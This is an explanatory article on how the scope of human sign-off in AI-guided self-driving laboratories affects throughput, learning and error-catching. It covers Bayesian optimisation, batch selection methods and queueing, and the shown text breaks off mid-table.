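# Approving single experiments, batches or whole campaigns in AI-guided laboratories

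## What a scientist can be asked to approve

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the results guide the next choice. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists build them for problems with far more possible recipes than anyone could try by hand. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the design to Eve, a robotic system for early-stage drug discovery that he and his colleagues described in 2015. He considers a robot part of a self-driving laboratory only when software selects the experiments and interprets the results, so a robot that works through a fixed list of recipes is ordinary automation.

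People still set the goal, restock the reagents and decide what the software may do without further approval. The approval unit is whatever a single human sign-off covers, which can be one movement of a robot arm, one experiment, or a series of experiments that runs for weeks.

### One proposal, from choice to result

Suppose a chemist wants to raise the yield of a reaction, which is the share of the starting material that becomes the desired product. Software may vary the temperature, the reaction time, the solvent and the amount of catalyst. A robot mixes and heats the ingredients, an instrument measures the product, and the budget covers 60 experiments.

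The chemist first has to tell the software what it may vary, which limits it must stay within and what it should maximise. The chemist can change any of this before the start without wasting reagents. The software then proposes an experiment, such as 40 minutes at 75 °C in acetonitrile with 2% catalyst. Before the experiment starts, a person can approve the recipe, edit it or reject it.

A control program then turns the recipe into many instrument commands. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for these laboratories, breaks a single liquid transfer into six movements, three that bring the pipette to the vessel and three that withdraw it in reverse order. A person or a checking program can inspect the commands at this point, and can still cancel the experiment while it waits in the queue. Once the robot has mixed the ingredients, the only option is to stop the experiment, which may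 save the equipment but does not bring back the reagents.

A scientist can also be asked to approve each result after the measurement. The software converts the instrument's signal into a yield, and a chemist who suspects a blocked needle or a failed transfer can reject that number before it is added to the software's data. An error that gets into the data can affect every later proposal, since they all draw on it. Automatic filters are a poor substitute for the chemist. Snapp and Brown (2023), in *Driving school for self-driving labs*, warn against rejecting outliers by algorithm, because the exceptional result that a search exists to find will probably look like an outlier too.

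### How the software picks the next experiment

*Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical materials problem has 5 to 15 adjustable variables, and that researchers who work by trial and error explore less than 0.1% of the feasible combinations. Many self-driving laboratories therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to past results. For any untried recipe, the model predicts a result (the mean) and estimates how far off that prediction might be (the standard deviation). An acquisition function combines these two numbers into one score, and the recipe with the highest score becomes the proposal.

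A common acquisition function is the upper confidence bound, which *Bayesian optimization for tuning and selecting hybrid-density functionals* (2019) writes as

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\kappa$ a weight that somebody has to choose. Another is expected improvement, the average amount by which the new result would beat the best one so far, with any shortfall counted as zero. Suppose the best yield so far is 70%, and the model offers these invented predictions for three candidates:

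| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | UCB, κ = 0.5 | UCB, κ = 1 | UCB, κ = 2 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 2 | **73** | 74 | 76 | 2.2 |
| B | 66 | 10 | 71 | **76** | 86 | **2.3** |
| C | 50 | 20 | 60 | 70 | **90** | 1.7 |

With a small $\kappa$, the software picks A, a safe choice close to the existing data. With $\kappa = 1$ it picks B, and with $\kappa = 2$ it picks C, where the model is most uncertain. The model and the data are the same in all three cases. A chemist who approves $\kappa$ has therefore decided much about which experiments will follow, perhaps without noticing.

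The example also shows how someone who reviews proposals one at a time could reject a useful experiment. The reason to test candidate B is that its predicted yield is uncertain, so it might do much better than predicted, and the result will give the model useful data either way. But the predicted yield is 66%, below the 70% already achieved, so a reviewer who goes by predicted yield would turn it down. Suppose B is run and yields 81%. The model's predictions for similar recipes then rise and become more certain, and the next proposal may be a recipe that would have scored badly an hour earlier.

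### Five sizes of approval

In the running example, the chemist could sign for any of the following.

| Approval unit | What the approver sees | What nobody knows at sign-off | Experiments per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument command | One action, such as heating a block to 75 °C | How the action will turn out, and often what the rest of the sequence will be | A fraction of one |
| Experiment | A complete recipe, with the model's prediction | Its result | One |
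| Batch | Six recipes side by side | All six results, including any that would have changed the other five choices | Six |
| Campaign with limits | The objective, the methods and materials, the ranges and the budget | Which experiments the software will choose, and their results | Up to 60 |
| Adaptive policy | The rule that turns results into the next experiment | The results, and so which path the rule will take | Every experiment the rule selects, in one campaign or several |

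Approval by command takes the most work. If each recipe needs four liquid transfers, the six-movement scheme gives 24 movements per experiment and 1,440 over the campaign, not counting heating. Each movement also gives the approver little to judge. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a similar problem with software agents that decide on one action at a time, which lose track of the overall goal and leave few natural points for a person to step in before an action with serious consequences. The Osprey framework, in use at a particle accelerator in Berkeley, writes out a complete plan before it acts, so the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps with the whole sequence in view.

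Scientists should still approve some single commands. Du, Yin and colleagues, who work mostly at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, recommend in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) that a person confirm instrument actions that are consequential or irreversible. But one of their tool servers is designed to move hardware as soon as it receives a command, and relies on the connected agent software to request approval. If that software doesn't, the command runs without human review.

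A batch is a set of experiments that the software chooses together before any of their results are known. Seeing the recipes together helps the reviewer spot near-duplicates that might pass unnoticed if reviewed on different days. However, the software can't use one experiment's result to choose another in the same batch, so it needs some other way to spread out its choices.

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) give a concrete example of a campaign with limits in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. In their Toronto laboratory, a language-model agent selects samples for a chemical analyser. The expert states the requirements, the agent drafts limits from them, and the expert reviews and approves the draft, which covers the objective, the metric, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the wells the agent may sample. Permission to run is a separate switch.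 Once it is on, the agent does not need a signature for each measurement. Because the agent writes the first draft of its own limits, the expert has to look for omissions as well as errors.

An adaptive policy is a rule that maps the results so far to the next experiment. Campaign limits fix which experiments the software may choose, whereas a policy fixes how it chooses among them. An example of a policy is "After each result, refit the model, run the recipe with the highest upper confidence bound at $\kappa = 1$, and stop after ten experiments without improvement." An approver can test such a rule on simulated results before the robot starts, but cannot realistically check every branch. Even if the laboratory recorded each yield only as high or low, a policy for ten experiments would contain 1,023 possible decision points, so the approver has to judge the rule as a whole. That may not be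 possible with a language-model agent, because there is no short rule to read, and the limits are then the main thing a person can inspect.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) offers a way to put a number on all this, the mandatory human-intervention rate:

$$R_H = \frac{N_{\text{gate}}}{N_{\text{decision}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{gate}}$ counts the points where a person must sign, and $N_{\text{decision}}$ counts the consequential decisions in the workflow. If each choice of recipe counts as one decision, approving every experiment separately gives a rate of 60/60, or 1. Approving batches of six gives 10/60, about 0.17, and approving the whole campaign once gives 1/60, about 0.017. The rate measures how often a person signs but does not measure how carefully they read.

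It is still more informative than the autonomy levels that many researchers borrow from self-driving cars. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) places the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, at the fourth of five levels. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) places the same laboratory at the fifth, and *Safe-SDL* treats full autonomy as not yet achievable. A reader cannot tell from an autonomy level what a person at the A-Lab approved.

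### Harm, waste and scientific worth

People ask for approval for at least three reasons, and the best reviewer for one is often the wrong reviewer for another.

Preventing harm requires someone who knows the chemicals and the machine, because limits that look harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. A temperature range up to 120 °C and a solvent list that includes acetonitrile are each unremarkable, but acetonitrile boils at about 82 °C, so a sealed vial of it builds up pressure at 120 °C. *Safe-SDL* calls the general problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", meaning that a command can be valid code and still be hazardous when the lab runs it. Much of this work should not depend on a person's approval. Du and colleagues want travel ranges, exposure bounds and interlocks in firmware or control software wherever possible, so that a request outside the limits fails before it reaches the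 hardware, regardless of what the agent intended or the reviewer missed.

Whoever is responsible for the instrument time and the budget should judge whether experiments are wasteful. Wasteful experiments are safe but pointless, such as repeats that add nothing or tests of candidates that nobody could ever make. Yu and colleagues describe an antibody-design system that keeps its search close to known, developable antibodies, because sequences with excellent mathematical scores can be impossible to manufacture. A reviewer of single recipes will also miss waste that accumulates over a campaign. Each of 60 cheap experiments may look worth running, and only someone looking at the whole campaign will see the case against the last 20. The cost of a single failure also affects how much autonomy is acceptable. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* accepts full autonomy as an aspiration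 for laboratories that own their equipment but rejects it for national facilities with many users, partly because a failure at an experimental station is so expensive.

A specialist in the subject should judge scientific worth. King, who is otherwise very optimistic about automated science, thinks people are still better at identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable. In the running example, the software might reach a 95% yield with a catalyst too expensive for anyone to use. The mistake would be in the objective, not in any single recipe. The approver of a campaign is shown the objective, but the approver of one recipe may never see it.

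Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, puts all three concerns into one score for the next experiment, which combines gains in prediction, explanation and novelty with penalties for cost and risk. This is a reasonable way to rank proposals, but it has a drawback as a basis for approval. A large enough expected discovery can outweigh a danger, which is the trade a safety reviewer is there to prevent.

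### Approval before action, and the power to stop

If nobody responds, an experiment that needs approval waits, while one that is only supervised goes ahead unless the person acts to prevent it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses the common terms "human in the loop", where a person influences most or all of the system's decisions, and "human on the loop", where a person watches but the system does not usually need them to continue.

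A laboratory can combine campaign approval with a way to interrupt the work. Liu and colleagues require approval of the campaign and also give the researcher an emergency stop that overrides every other permission. The stop is more useful when problems develop slowly. A chemist has time to interrupt a 40-minute heating step that is going wrong, but hardly any to interrupt a pipette that is about to hit the edge of a plate. The stop also depends on the researcher paying attention, and *Safe-SDL* cautions that operators become less vigilant when they face too many data streams.

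Scientists can supervise a campaign by adjusting it as it runs, not only by stepping in during an emergency. Snapp and Brown ran more than 25,000 experiments over two years in a laboratory that tests 3D-printed structures. They adjusted many settings along the way, including the ranges and the acquisition function, without making the robot wait. They call this taking part in the process "without being in the loop". By contrast, they report that in most campaigns published by 2023, meaningful human involvement ended once the set-up was complete, apart from restocking materials.

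### The question, and the evidence for an answer

The size of the unit a scientist approves can affect how many experiments a laboratory completes, what it learns from them, and which errors a person can still catch. A chemist who approves each recipe can use all the earlier results, but the instrument may sit idle until the approval is given. Approving the whole campaign at once avoids this delay, but the chemist has to decide before seeing any results. A chemist who approves 60 recipes separately may not catch more mistakes than one who approves the campaign once, since someone who has just approved 59 sensible recipes may not read the sixtieth carefully.

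No published study appears to have run one laboratory under several approval units and compared the outcomes, so the evidence is indirect and varies widely in strength. Waiting times can be calculated exactly once somebody supplies the figures. Simulations can estimate the loss from missing results, but real chemistry may not resemble the simulated reaction. Regulators of clinical trials have experience of approving adaptive rules in advance, but the risks there are to patients rather than vials. A report from one laboratory can show that an arrangement worked there, but not that another would have done worse. Experiments on human reviewers can isolate a cause, and they are more relevant here the closer the task is to reading a recipe. Research on software teams covers many organisations, but it mostly records associations, and a team can often reverse a bad release, while a laboratory cannot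 unmix a vial.

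## Calculation: how the approval unit changes what an instrument can run

Suppose each experiment in the chemist's campaign takes one hour, with 40 minutes for heating and 20 for mixing and measurement. The robot runs one experiment at a time, can work day and night, and never breaks down. The software chooses each recipe instantly. The chemist works from 09:00 to 17:00 every day and answers each request after 30 minutes. All the timings in this calculation are made up.

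### One instrument under three approval units

If the chemist approves each experiment separately, and the software proposes the next one only after the last result, the robot starts at 09:30 and has a result at 10:30. The chemist approves the next experiment at 11:00, and the cycle repeats every 90 minutes. The chemist approves the sixth at 17:00, as they leave, and it ends at 18:00. The robot is then idle until morning. A chemist could run six experiments a day without a robot. *Infrastructure First* (2026), which argues for automated laboratories in the Global South, puts manual work at a few experiments per operator a day, and rarely above ten reactions in organic synthesis.

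With two batches a day, the chemist approves seven recipes at 09:30 and the robot finishes them at 16:30. The software then proposes 16 more, which the chemist approves at 17:00 and the robot finishes at 09:00 the next morning. The robot therefore runs 23 experiments a day, compared with 24 when the chemist approves the whole campaign at once.

| What the chemist approves | Experiments a day | Idle hours a day | Model updates a day | 60 experiments finish |
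|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each experiment, none in advance | 6 | 18 | 6 | Day 10, 18:00 |
| Batches of 7 and 16 | 23 | 1 | 2 | Day 3, midnight |
| The whole campaign | 24 | 0 | 24 | Day 3, 21:30 |

A model update counts here only if new results arrive in time to change the next choice.

Fifteen of the 18 idle hours under separate approval fall at night, so a faster reviewer would not help much. If the reviewer answered in five minutes instead of 30, the total would rise from six experiments to eight.

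Batches recover 17 of the 18 hours. Campaign approval recovers the remaining hour, and over 60 experiments it saves only two and a half hours. Its main benefit is that the software can adapt more often. With campaign approval, the software gets 59 chances to use new results before the 60 experiments run out, compared with five for batches. Approving each experiment separately also gives 59, but spreads them over ten days. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that longer operating hours can increase throughput without improving sample efficiency, which is how much a laboratory learns from each experiment. The value of the 54 extra updates depends on how well the software can choose experiments while results are missing, which is a question for theory and simulation.

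This advantage disappears if the hardware processes a batch at once. In *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery*, a materials scientist describes a search for organic laser molecules in which the robot made and measured about 15 candidates together in a day. No results arrive until such a batch finishes, so campaign approval could not add updates within it. A rate of 15 experiments a day could therefore allow 15 updates or only one. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that throughput reports state the batch duration, the number of parallel devices and the cost of failed attempts and retries.

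### Keeping a stock of approved proposals

The chemist can also keep the robot busy while still approving every recipe separately, by approving some of them ahead of time. The stock has to last until the next approval:

$$S \ge r \times G$$

where $S$ is the number of approved proposals in hand, $r$ the number of experiments the robot runs per hour and $G$ the longest gap in reviewing, in hours. From 17:00 to 09:00 is 16 hours, so the chemist must leave 16 approved recipes each evening. A seventeenth covers the half hour before the first answer of the morning. During the day, one recipe in hand is enough.

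A chemist who takes weekends off needs to approve far more recipes at once. Friday at 17:00 to Monday at 09:00 is 64 hours, enough time for 64 recipes, and the whole budget is 60. Keeping the robot busy over a weekend would therefore mean approving the entire campaign in advance, as a fixed list chosen without using any of the results.

The drawback of a stock is that its proposals become outdated as results arrive. The last of the 16 overnight recipes starts at 08:00, when 15 results are available that the software did not have when it chose that recipe. Suppose the second experiment of the night is candidate B from the earlier example, and it yields 81%. The software chose the remaining 14 recipes when the best known yield was 70%. The robot will still run all 14, although some may no longer be useful.

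Yeow, Xiao and colleagues describe a real stock of this kind in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*. Their mobile robot in Liverpool tests catalysts that produce hydrogen under light, in batches of 16 vials, and takes its work from a folder that holds one file per batch. In March 2026, the human team drew up six batches at once, or 96 experiments. The team was reading results from the first two batches the day after generating the recipes, but batch 7 was the first that could build on them.

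That stock probably went out of date slowly, because most of it was a broad survey with each recipe in triplicate. The later batches would have gone out of date much faster, because the team based each one on what it had just found. It tested platinum loadings of up to 15% in batch 7, 20% in batch 8 and 25% in batch 9, so it could hardly have approved the batch 9 recipes along with the survey.

One way to slow the ageing is to approve more recipes than the robot can run. If the chemist approves 40 in the evening, the software can pick the most promising remaining recipe after each result, and 24 will be left over in the morning. The chemist still signs off on every experiment. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that can similarly choose among approved wells. But if each recipe takes five minutes to review, the chemist spends two hours on the 24 left over, which may never run.

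### When the reviewer becomes the bottleneck

At five minutes per recipe, 24 reviews take two hours a day, which is a lot of a chemist's time but possible. An eight-hour day has room for 96 reviews, enough for four instruments running one-hour experiments or one instrument that finishes an experiment every 15 minutes. Beyond that, proposals arrive faster than the chemist can review them, and a stock of approved recipes doesn't help because the chemist can't fill it.

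Delays grow well before the reviewer reaches that limit. If proposals arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from proposal to decision as

$$W = \frac{s}{1-\rho}$$

where $s$ is the average review time and $\rho$ the fraction of working time the reviewer spends reviewing. With five-minute reviews, a proposal takes ten minutes on average when the reviewer is busy half the time, and 50 minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time.

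Review time also complicates the batch schedule. If the chemist has to answer within 30 minutes, each of the 16 recipes in the evening batch gets less than two minutes. At five minutes each, the chemist needs 80 minutes, so the software has to propose the batch by 15:40, without the last daytime result, which is a small loss. With campaign approval, the chemist could spend five hours reviewing the campaign limits and still take no longer than 60 separate five-minute reviews would.

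The Liverpool team's time log provides a rough check on the five-minute figure. Yeow and colleagues recorded 34.65 person-hours for ten batches. Their caption gives 320 experiments, but ten batches of 16 make 160, or 13 minutes each. The total is a plain sum of the entries, so it is too low if the team logged group meetings by their length rather than multiplying by the number of people present. It also includes time spent reading results and inventing hypotheses, which is more work than approving a finished recipe. Batch 9, which had several new ideas in it, took about 17 minutes per experiment, while batch 10, which only repeated the three best recipes, took less than three. Five minutes is probably more than enough for a familiar recipe but too short for an unfamiliar one, and it makes no allowance for falling vigilance.

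Software can propose experiments much faster than anyone can review them. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) contrasts a scientist who might propose a handful of follow-up experiments a week with an agent that can easily produce hundreds of variants an hour. Reviewing 200 of them would take nearly 17 hours, and the robot can run only 24 a day. The software should therefore rank its proposals and show the chemist only those with a chance of running.

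### Runs of one minute and runs of three days

If each experiment takes one minute, separate approval allows 15 experiments a day out of a possible 1,440. Reviewing all 1,440 would take 120 hours a day, the work of 15 full-time reviewers. Two batches of 420 and 960 would keep the robot busy for 23 hours, as before, but nobody can read 960 recipes in half an hour. In practice, the chemist would be approving the ranges or the rule that produced the list, which for a reviewer is almost the same as approving a campaign.

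Some laboratories already work at this speed. *Infrastructure First* cites one that can make up to 6,048 thin films a day, or one every 14 seconds. A five-minute review of each film would take 504 hours for one day's output.

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model agent on a platform that can measure a contact angle (the angle at which a droplet meets a surface) about once a minute. The operator told the agent to work in small steps and get explicit approval for each. The session produced 28 evaluations in 2 hours 38 minutes, or one every five to six minutes. The agent also spent part of the session writing and correcting its program, so approvals can't account for all of the lost time.

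When each experiment takes three days, a 30-minute review adds less than 1% to each cycle, and ten experiments take about 30 days under any approval unit. A result that arrives just after the chemist has left causes a longer delay, but even a wait of 16.5 hours adds less than a quarter to the cycle, and having one approved recipe ready would prevent it. The approval unit hardly affects throughput here, but it still affects learning, because the software can't act on any result for a month if the robot runs a batch of ten one after another. Separate approval is then the better choice, since it takes up almost no instrument time and the chemist has only one recipe to read every three days.

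Steps this long do occur. The Liverpool team stirred its catalyst mixtures for 72 hours before the robot could use them. But a chemist can stir many flasks at once, and when slow steps can run in parallel, it is best to approve them as a batch.

Review can also add no delay when an experiment has to wait anyway. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* notes that experiments in shared cloud laboratories often sit in instrument queues, so a cycle takes longer than the run. If the laboratory lets a proposal join the queue before approval, the chemist can review it during that wait.

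### Timings from working laboratories

The closest match to the one-hour example is a flow-chemistry campaign, also by Möller and colleagues, in which the agent sent reactions to the platform one at a time and measurements arrived roughly every hour. Over 5 days and 8 hours, the platform worked for 34 hours and stood idle for 94. A stop to prepare hardware accounted for 45 of the idle hours, and nights accounted for much of the rest, even though the software could run unattended overnight. Excluding the hardware stop, the platform was busy 41% of the time, compared with the calculated 25% for separate approval and 96% for batches.

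Approvals do not account for all of that idle time. A technician had to certify the vial layout before the chemistry could begin, and the operator changed the objective partway through. Analytical failures also spoiled three runs, while the other 23 gave valid results. At that failure rate, a robot running 24 experiments a day would produce about 21 usable results.

Other instruments are fast enough to overload a reviewer. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), an agent agreed on a goal with a researcher, then ran 151 experiments in 20.8 hours to commission a nuclear magnetic resonance instrument. That is about one experiment every eight minutes. At that rate, a 16-hour night would require 116 approved proposals. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 151 experiments would have needed 12.6 hours, more than a working day.

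Many robots cannot run all night, however many experiments the chemist has approved. Anker, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design*, made gold nanoparticles with a robot at a Swedish X-ray facility. Each sample should have taken 17 minutes but took 44, and the robot completed at most seven in a row without help. Seven samples take about five hours, so if a chemist approved a whole night's samples, the robot would have a mechanical problem long before morning. The chemist could approve seven samples at a time and lose little instrument time, because someone has to attend to the robot after the seventh anyway.

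## Theory and simulation: choosing experiments before earlier results arrive

The 54 extra model updates that campaign approval allows matter less if the software can choose experiments well without them. An experiment is pending until its result arrives, and the model treats it the same whether it is waiting for a signature, queued or already heating.

### Why the eight best scores are nearly the same recipe

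Suppose the chemist asks for a batch of eight. Taking the eight highest-scoring recipes tends to give eight versions of one recipe, because the model predicts similar yields for similar recipes. If a reaction at 75 °C scores highest, the same reaction at 74 °C or 76 °C will score almost as high, so the top eight may all lie within a few degrees of each other. Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, tested this method with batches of ten, along with a cruder one that runs the top recipe ten times, and both did poorly.

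Adding a fourth candidate to the earlier example with A, B and C shows the problem on a small scale. The new candidate, B2, is B at a temperature 1 °C higher. Suppose the model gives the yields of B and B2 a correlation of 0.95, while A and C are too different from B for B's result to affect the predictions for A and C. The best yield so far is still 70%, κ is 1, and the numbers are again invented.

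| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | UCB | Expected improvement | Standard deviation, B pending | UCB, B pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 2 | 74 | 2.2 | 2 | **74** |
| B | 66 | 10 | **76** | **2.3** | – | – |
| B2 | 65.5 | 10 | 75.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 68.6 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 70 | 1.7 | 20 | 70 |

The two highest upper confidence bounds belong to B and B2, so the obvious method would spend two experiments on one question.

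### Working out a batch of two

One remedy is to score the batch as a whole. Joint expected improvement is the average amount by which the best result in the batch would beat the best result so far:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x_1,\dots,x_q)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \max_i Y(x_i)-y_{\text{best}}\right)\right]$$

where $Y(x_i)$ is the unknown yield of recipe $x_i$ and $q$ is the size of the batch. B alone has an expected improvement of 2.3. Adding B2 raises the joint figure only to 2.6, because B2 will probably succeed or fail along with B. Adding C raises it to 3.7 and adding A to 3.9, so the best pair is B and A.

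In *Kriging is well-suited to parallelize optimization* (2010), Ginsbourger, Le Riche and Carraro derive an exact formula for batches of two recipes and use simulation for larger ones. The computer draws a set of correlated yields from the model, records how far the best of them beats the current best, and averages over many draws (10,000 in their test). Evaluating one batch this way is easy, but finding the best batch of eight recipes with four variables each is hard because the software has to search over 32 numbers at once. *Asynchronous ε-Greedy Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) says this search takes too much computation to be practical for large batches.

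Desautels and his co-authors found a cheaper way, which they call GP-BUCB. It works with a Gaussian process, the usual model in Bayesian optimisation, which also gives each pair of recipes a correlation. In such a model, once its settings are fixed, the standard deviation depends on where the experiments were run and not on what they yielded. The software can therefore work out how much a pending experiment will reduce its uncertainty before the result exists. It chooses the next recipe by

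$$x_t=\arg\max_x\left[\mu_{\text{known}}(x)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\sigma_{\text{known + pending}}(x)\right]$$

The mean $\mu$ depends only on the results already received, the standard deviation $\sigma$ also takes the pending experiments into account, and $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ plays the same role as κ.

In the example, the software first chooses B. If the measurement is exact, knowing B's yield will reduce the standard deviation of B2 from 10 to 3.1, a factor of $\sqrt{1-0.95^2}$, or 0.31. The upper confidence bound of B2 falls to 68.6, so A becomes the second choice, as it was under joint expected improvement.

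Now suppose the software could have waited for B's result. If B yields 81%, the prediction for B2 rises from 65.5% to 79.8% and its upper confidence bound rises to 82.9%, well above A's bound of 74%. A sequential search would then run B2, but the batch has already committed its second experiment to A. If B yields 55%, both methods run A. They choose different second experiments only when B yields more than about 71.7%, which has a probability of about 29% under the model.

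Treating pending experiments as if they had reduced the uncertainty makes the model's uncertainty smaller than its data justify late in a large batch. Desautels and colleagues correct for this by increasing $\beta_t$, which widens the uncertainty again. The size of the increase depends on $C$, a limit on how much information the pending experiments could provide, and the guarantee on total regret worsens by a factor of $e^{C}$.

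### Invented results and other shortcuts

The constant liar, one of the shortcuts that Ginsbourger and colleagues propose, gives the model an invented result for each pending experiment. The software picks the recipe with the highest expected improvement, records an invented yield for it, updates the model and picks again. Once the batch is full, it deletes the invented yields and waits for the real ones. In the example, recording the best yield so far, 70%, for B cuts the expected improvement of B2 from 2.1 to 0.9, so the software chooses A. A lower invented yield would push the search further from B.

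A variant, the Kriging believer, records the model's own prediction instead of a constant. ("Kriging" is an older name for this kind of model, from mining.) It failed badly in their test on a standard function with three equally good minima. From the same nine starting points, each method chose ten more without seeing a result. The constant liar with the best observed value improved on the starting points by 8.37, and the other two versions by 7.86 and 6.25. The Kriging believer did not improve on them at all. Its first prediction was far better than the true value, an error that one real result would have exposed. The method treated that prediction as a real result and placed nearly all the remaining points beside the first.

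On the same function, Ginsbourger and colleagues generated 2,000 random designs for every batch size from one to ten. Their shortcuts, including the constant liar, did as well as the best of these designs. The believer has done better on other problems. Roux, Tillier and colleagues (2020) fit numerical models of metal forming and similar processes, and found both the believer and the constant liar suitable, though they got the most worthwhile speed-ups with only a few calculations in parallel.

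Local penalisation, which González, Dai and colleagues proposed in 2015, leaves the model alone and lowers the scores around each pending experiment. It assumes that the yield can change by at most $L$ percentage points per degree. If a pending recipe $x_j$ turns out well below the best attainable yield $y_{\max}$, the optimum must then be some distance away. The method multiplies the score of each candidate $x$, which has to be positive, by the probability that $x$ lies outside this excluded zone:

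$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{L\,\lVert x-x_j\rVert-y_{\max}+\mu(x_j)}{\sigma(x_j)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take B as pending, with a best attainable yield of 90% and a limit of two points per degree. A recipe 1 °C away keeps about 1% of its score, one 12 °C away keeps half, and one 20 °C away keeps about 95%. The weakness is that somebody has to estimate $L$ and $y_{\max}$. If $L$ is too high, the zones shrink and the near-duplicates return.

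Contal, Buffoni and colleagues (2013), in *Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration*, choose some experiments in each batch for their promise, using the upper confidence bound, and others only for exploration. They prove that, for a fixed number of rounds, batches of $K$ improve the regret bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{K}$. Eight instruments would therefore improve it by a factor of only about 2.8.

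### Thompson sampling, and instruments that do not wait for each other

Thompson sampling uses randomness to spread out its choices. The model is consistent with many possible relationships between recipe and yield. The software draws one at random, runs whichever recipe is best under that draw, and draws again for the next instrument. One draw might give yields of 71% for recipe A, 79% for B and 44% for C, so the first instrument runs B. The next might give 73%, 62% and 68%, so the second runs A. Two instruments can still run nearly the same recipe, but this is unlikely when several different recipes could plausibly be the best.

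A laboratory with several instruments can use any of these methods synchronously or asynchronously. In synchronous operation, the software assigns one experiment to each instrument and waits for all of them to finish before choosing again. In asynchronous operation, it gives each instrument a new experiment as soon as that instrument is free. This keeps the instruments busier, but the software always chooses without the results of experiments still running on the other instruments. With three instruments, the software can use three results to choose the fourth experiment in synchronous operation, but only one in asynchronous operation.

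Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, worked out which effect is larger. They assume that the unknown function really is a draw from the Gaussian process the software uses, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the duration of an experiment is random and unrelated to the recipe. Their measure is the gap between the best possible result and the best one found. After $n$ experiments, it is at most about

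$$\sqrt{\frac{\xi\,\log(n)\,\Psi_n}{n}}$$

Here $\Psi_n$ measures how much $n$ experiments could reveal about the function, and $\xi$ is the penalty for choosing experiments before earlier results arrive, which a sequential search avoids. In a parallel search, starting with experiments spread over the most uncertain recipes keeps $\xi$ below a constant. Apart from that constant, $n$ parallel experiments are then about as good as $n$ sequential ones, so the better approach is the one that lets a laboratory finish more experiments in the time it has.

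Asynchronous operation completes more experiments in the same time. If durations are spread evenly between 30 and 90 minutes, a synchronous round with four instruments lasts 78 minutes on average, because all four wait for the slowest. That gives about 74 experiments a day. Asynchronous instruments don't wait for each other, so they average 60 minutes per experiment and complete about 96 a day. The advantage is larger with more instruments, or when a few experiments take much longer than the rest.

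Their tests mostly agree with the theory. For a given number of experiments, sequential search did best and synchronous search did slightly better than asynchronous, as expected. For a given amount of time, asynchronous Thompson sampling came first or tied for first on the test functions. They also used it to choose the layer sizes of an image-recognition network, with four processors and a two-hour limit. Training one network took between 4 and 16 minutes depending on its size, which breaks the assumption that duration is unrelated to the recipe. The two synchronous methods completed 56 to 68 trials, and asynchronous Thompson sampling completed 80 to 88. The synchronous methods' final networks reached about 74% and 77% accuracy, compared with about 80% for asynchronous Thompson sampling. Asynchronous random selection reached 76%, better than one of the two synchronous methods.

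Materials researchers have also run an asynchronous campaign across several laboratories. *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023) describes a search for molecules that amplify light in organic solid-state lasers, in which a cloud-based system coordinated robots at different sites. The Acceleration Consortium, the Toronto organisation behind the work, reports in *Published in the journal Science* (2024) that six teams in five laboratories found at least 21 top-performing candidates in a two-month campaign. The Consortium had reason to present the result favourably. Asynchronous choice suits such a project because one site's delay need not stop the others. But the teams did not run a synchronous campaign for comparison, so it is unclear how much the asynchronous arrangement contributed to the result.

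A single robot can have as many pending experiments as a large laboratory. The software chooses the chemist's 16 fixed overnight recipes without seeing results from any of them, just as it would for 16 instruments running together, but 16 instruments would finish in an hour. A long review delay on one robot therefore makes the software choose experiments with as little information as it would have in parallel work, without the time savings.

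### How few decision points are enough

Statisticians have studied the number of batches separately from their size, mainly because of clinical trials. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, consider a doctor with two treatments and $T$ patients who may look at the results only at the end of each of $M$ batches. (A "bandit" is a set of options with unknown average payoffs, after the slot machine.) Their policy gives both treatments equally often until one is clearly better, and then uses only that one. If neither is clearly better by the last batch, it uses the one that is ahead. With well-chosen batch sizes, the worst-case total regret grows roughly as

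$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

and no policy with $M$ batches can do much better. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to any number of options. The following values ignore constants and logarithms, so they show how quickly the penalty shrinks and do not predict a regret.

| Batches | Exponent | 60 experiments | 1,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 1,000 |
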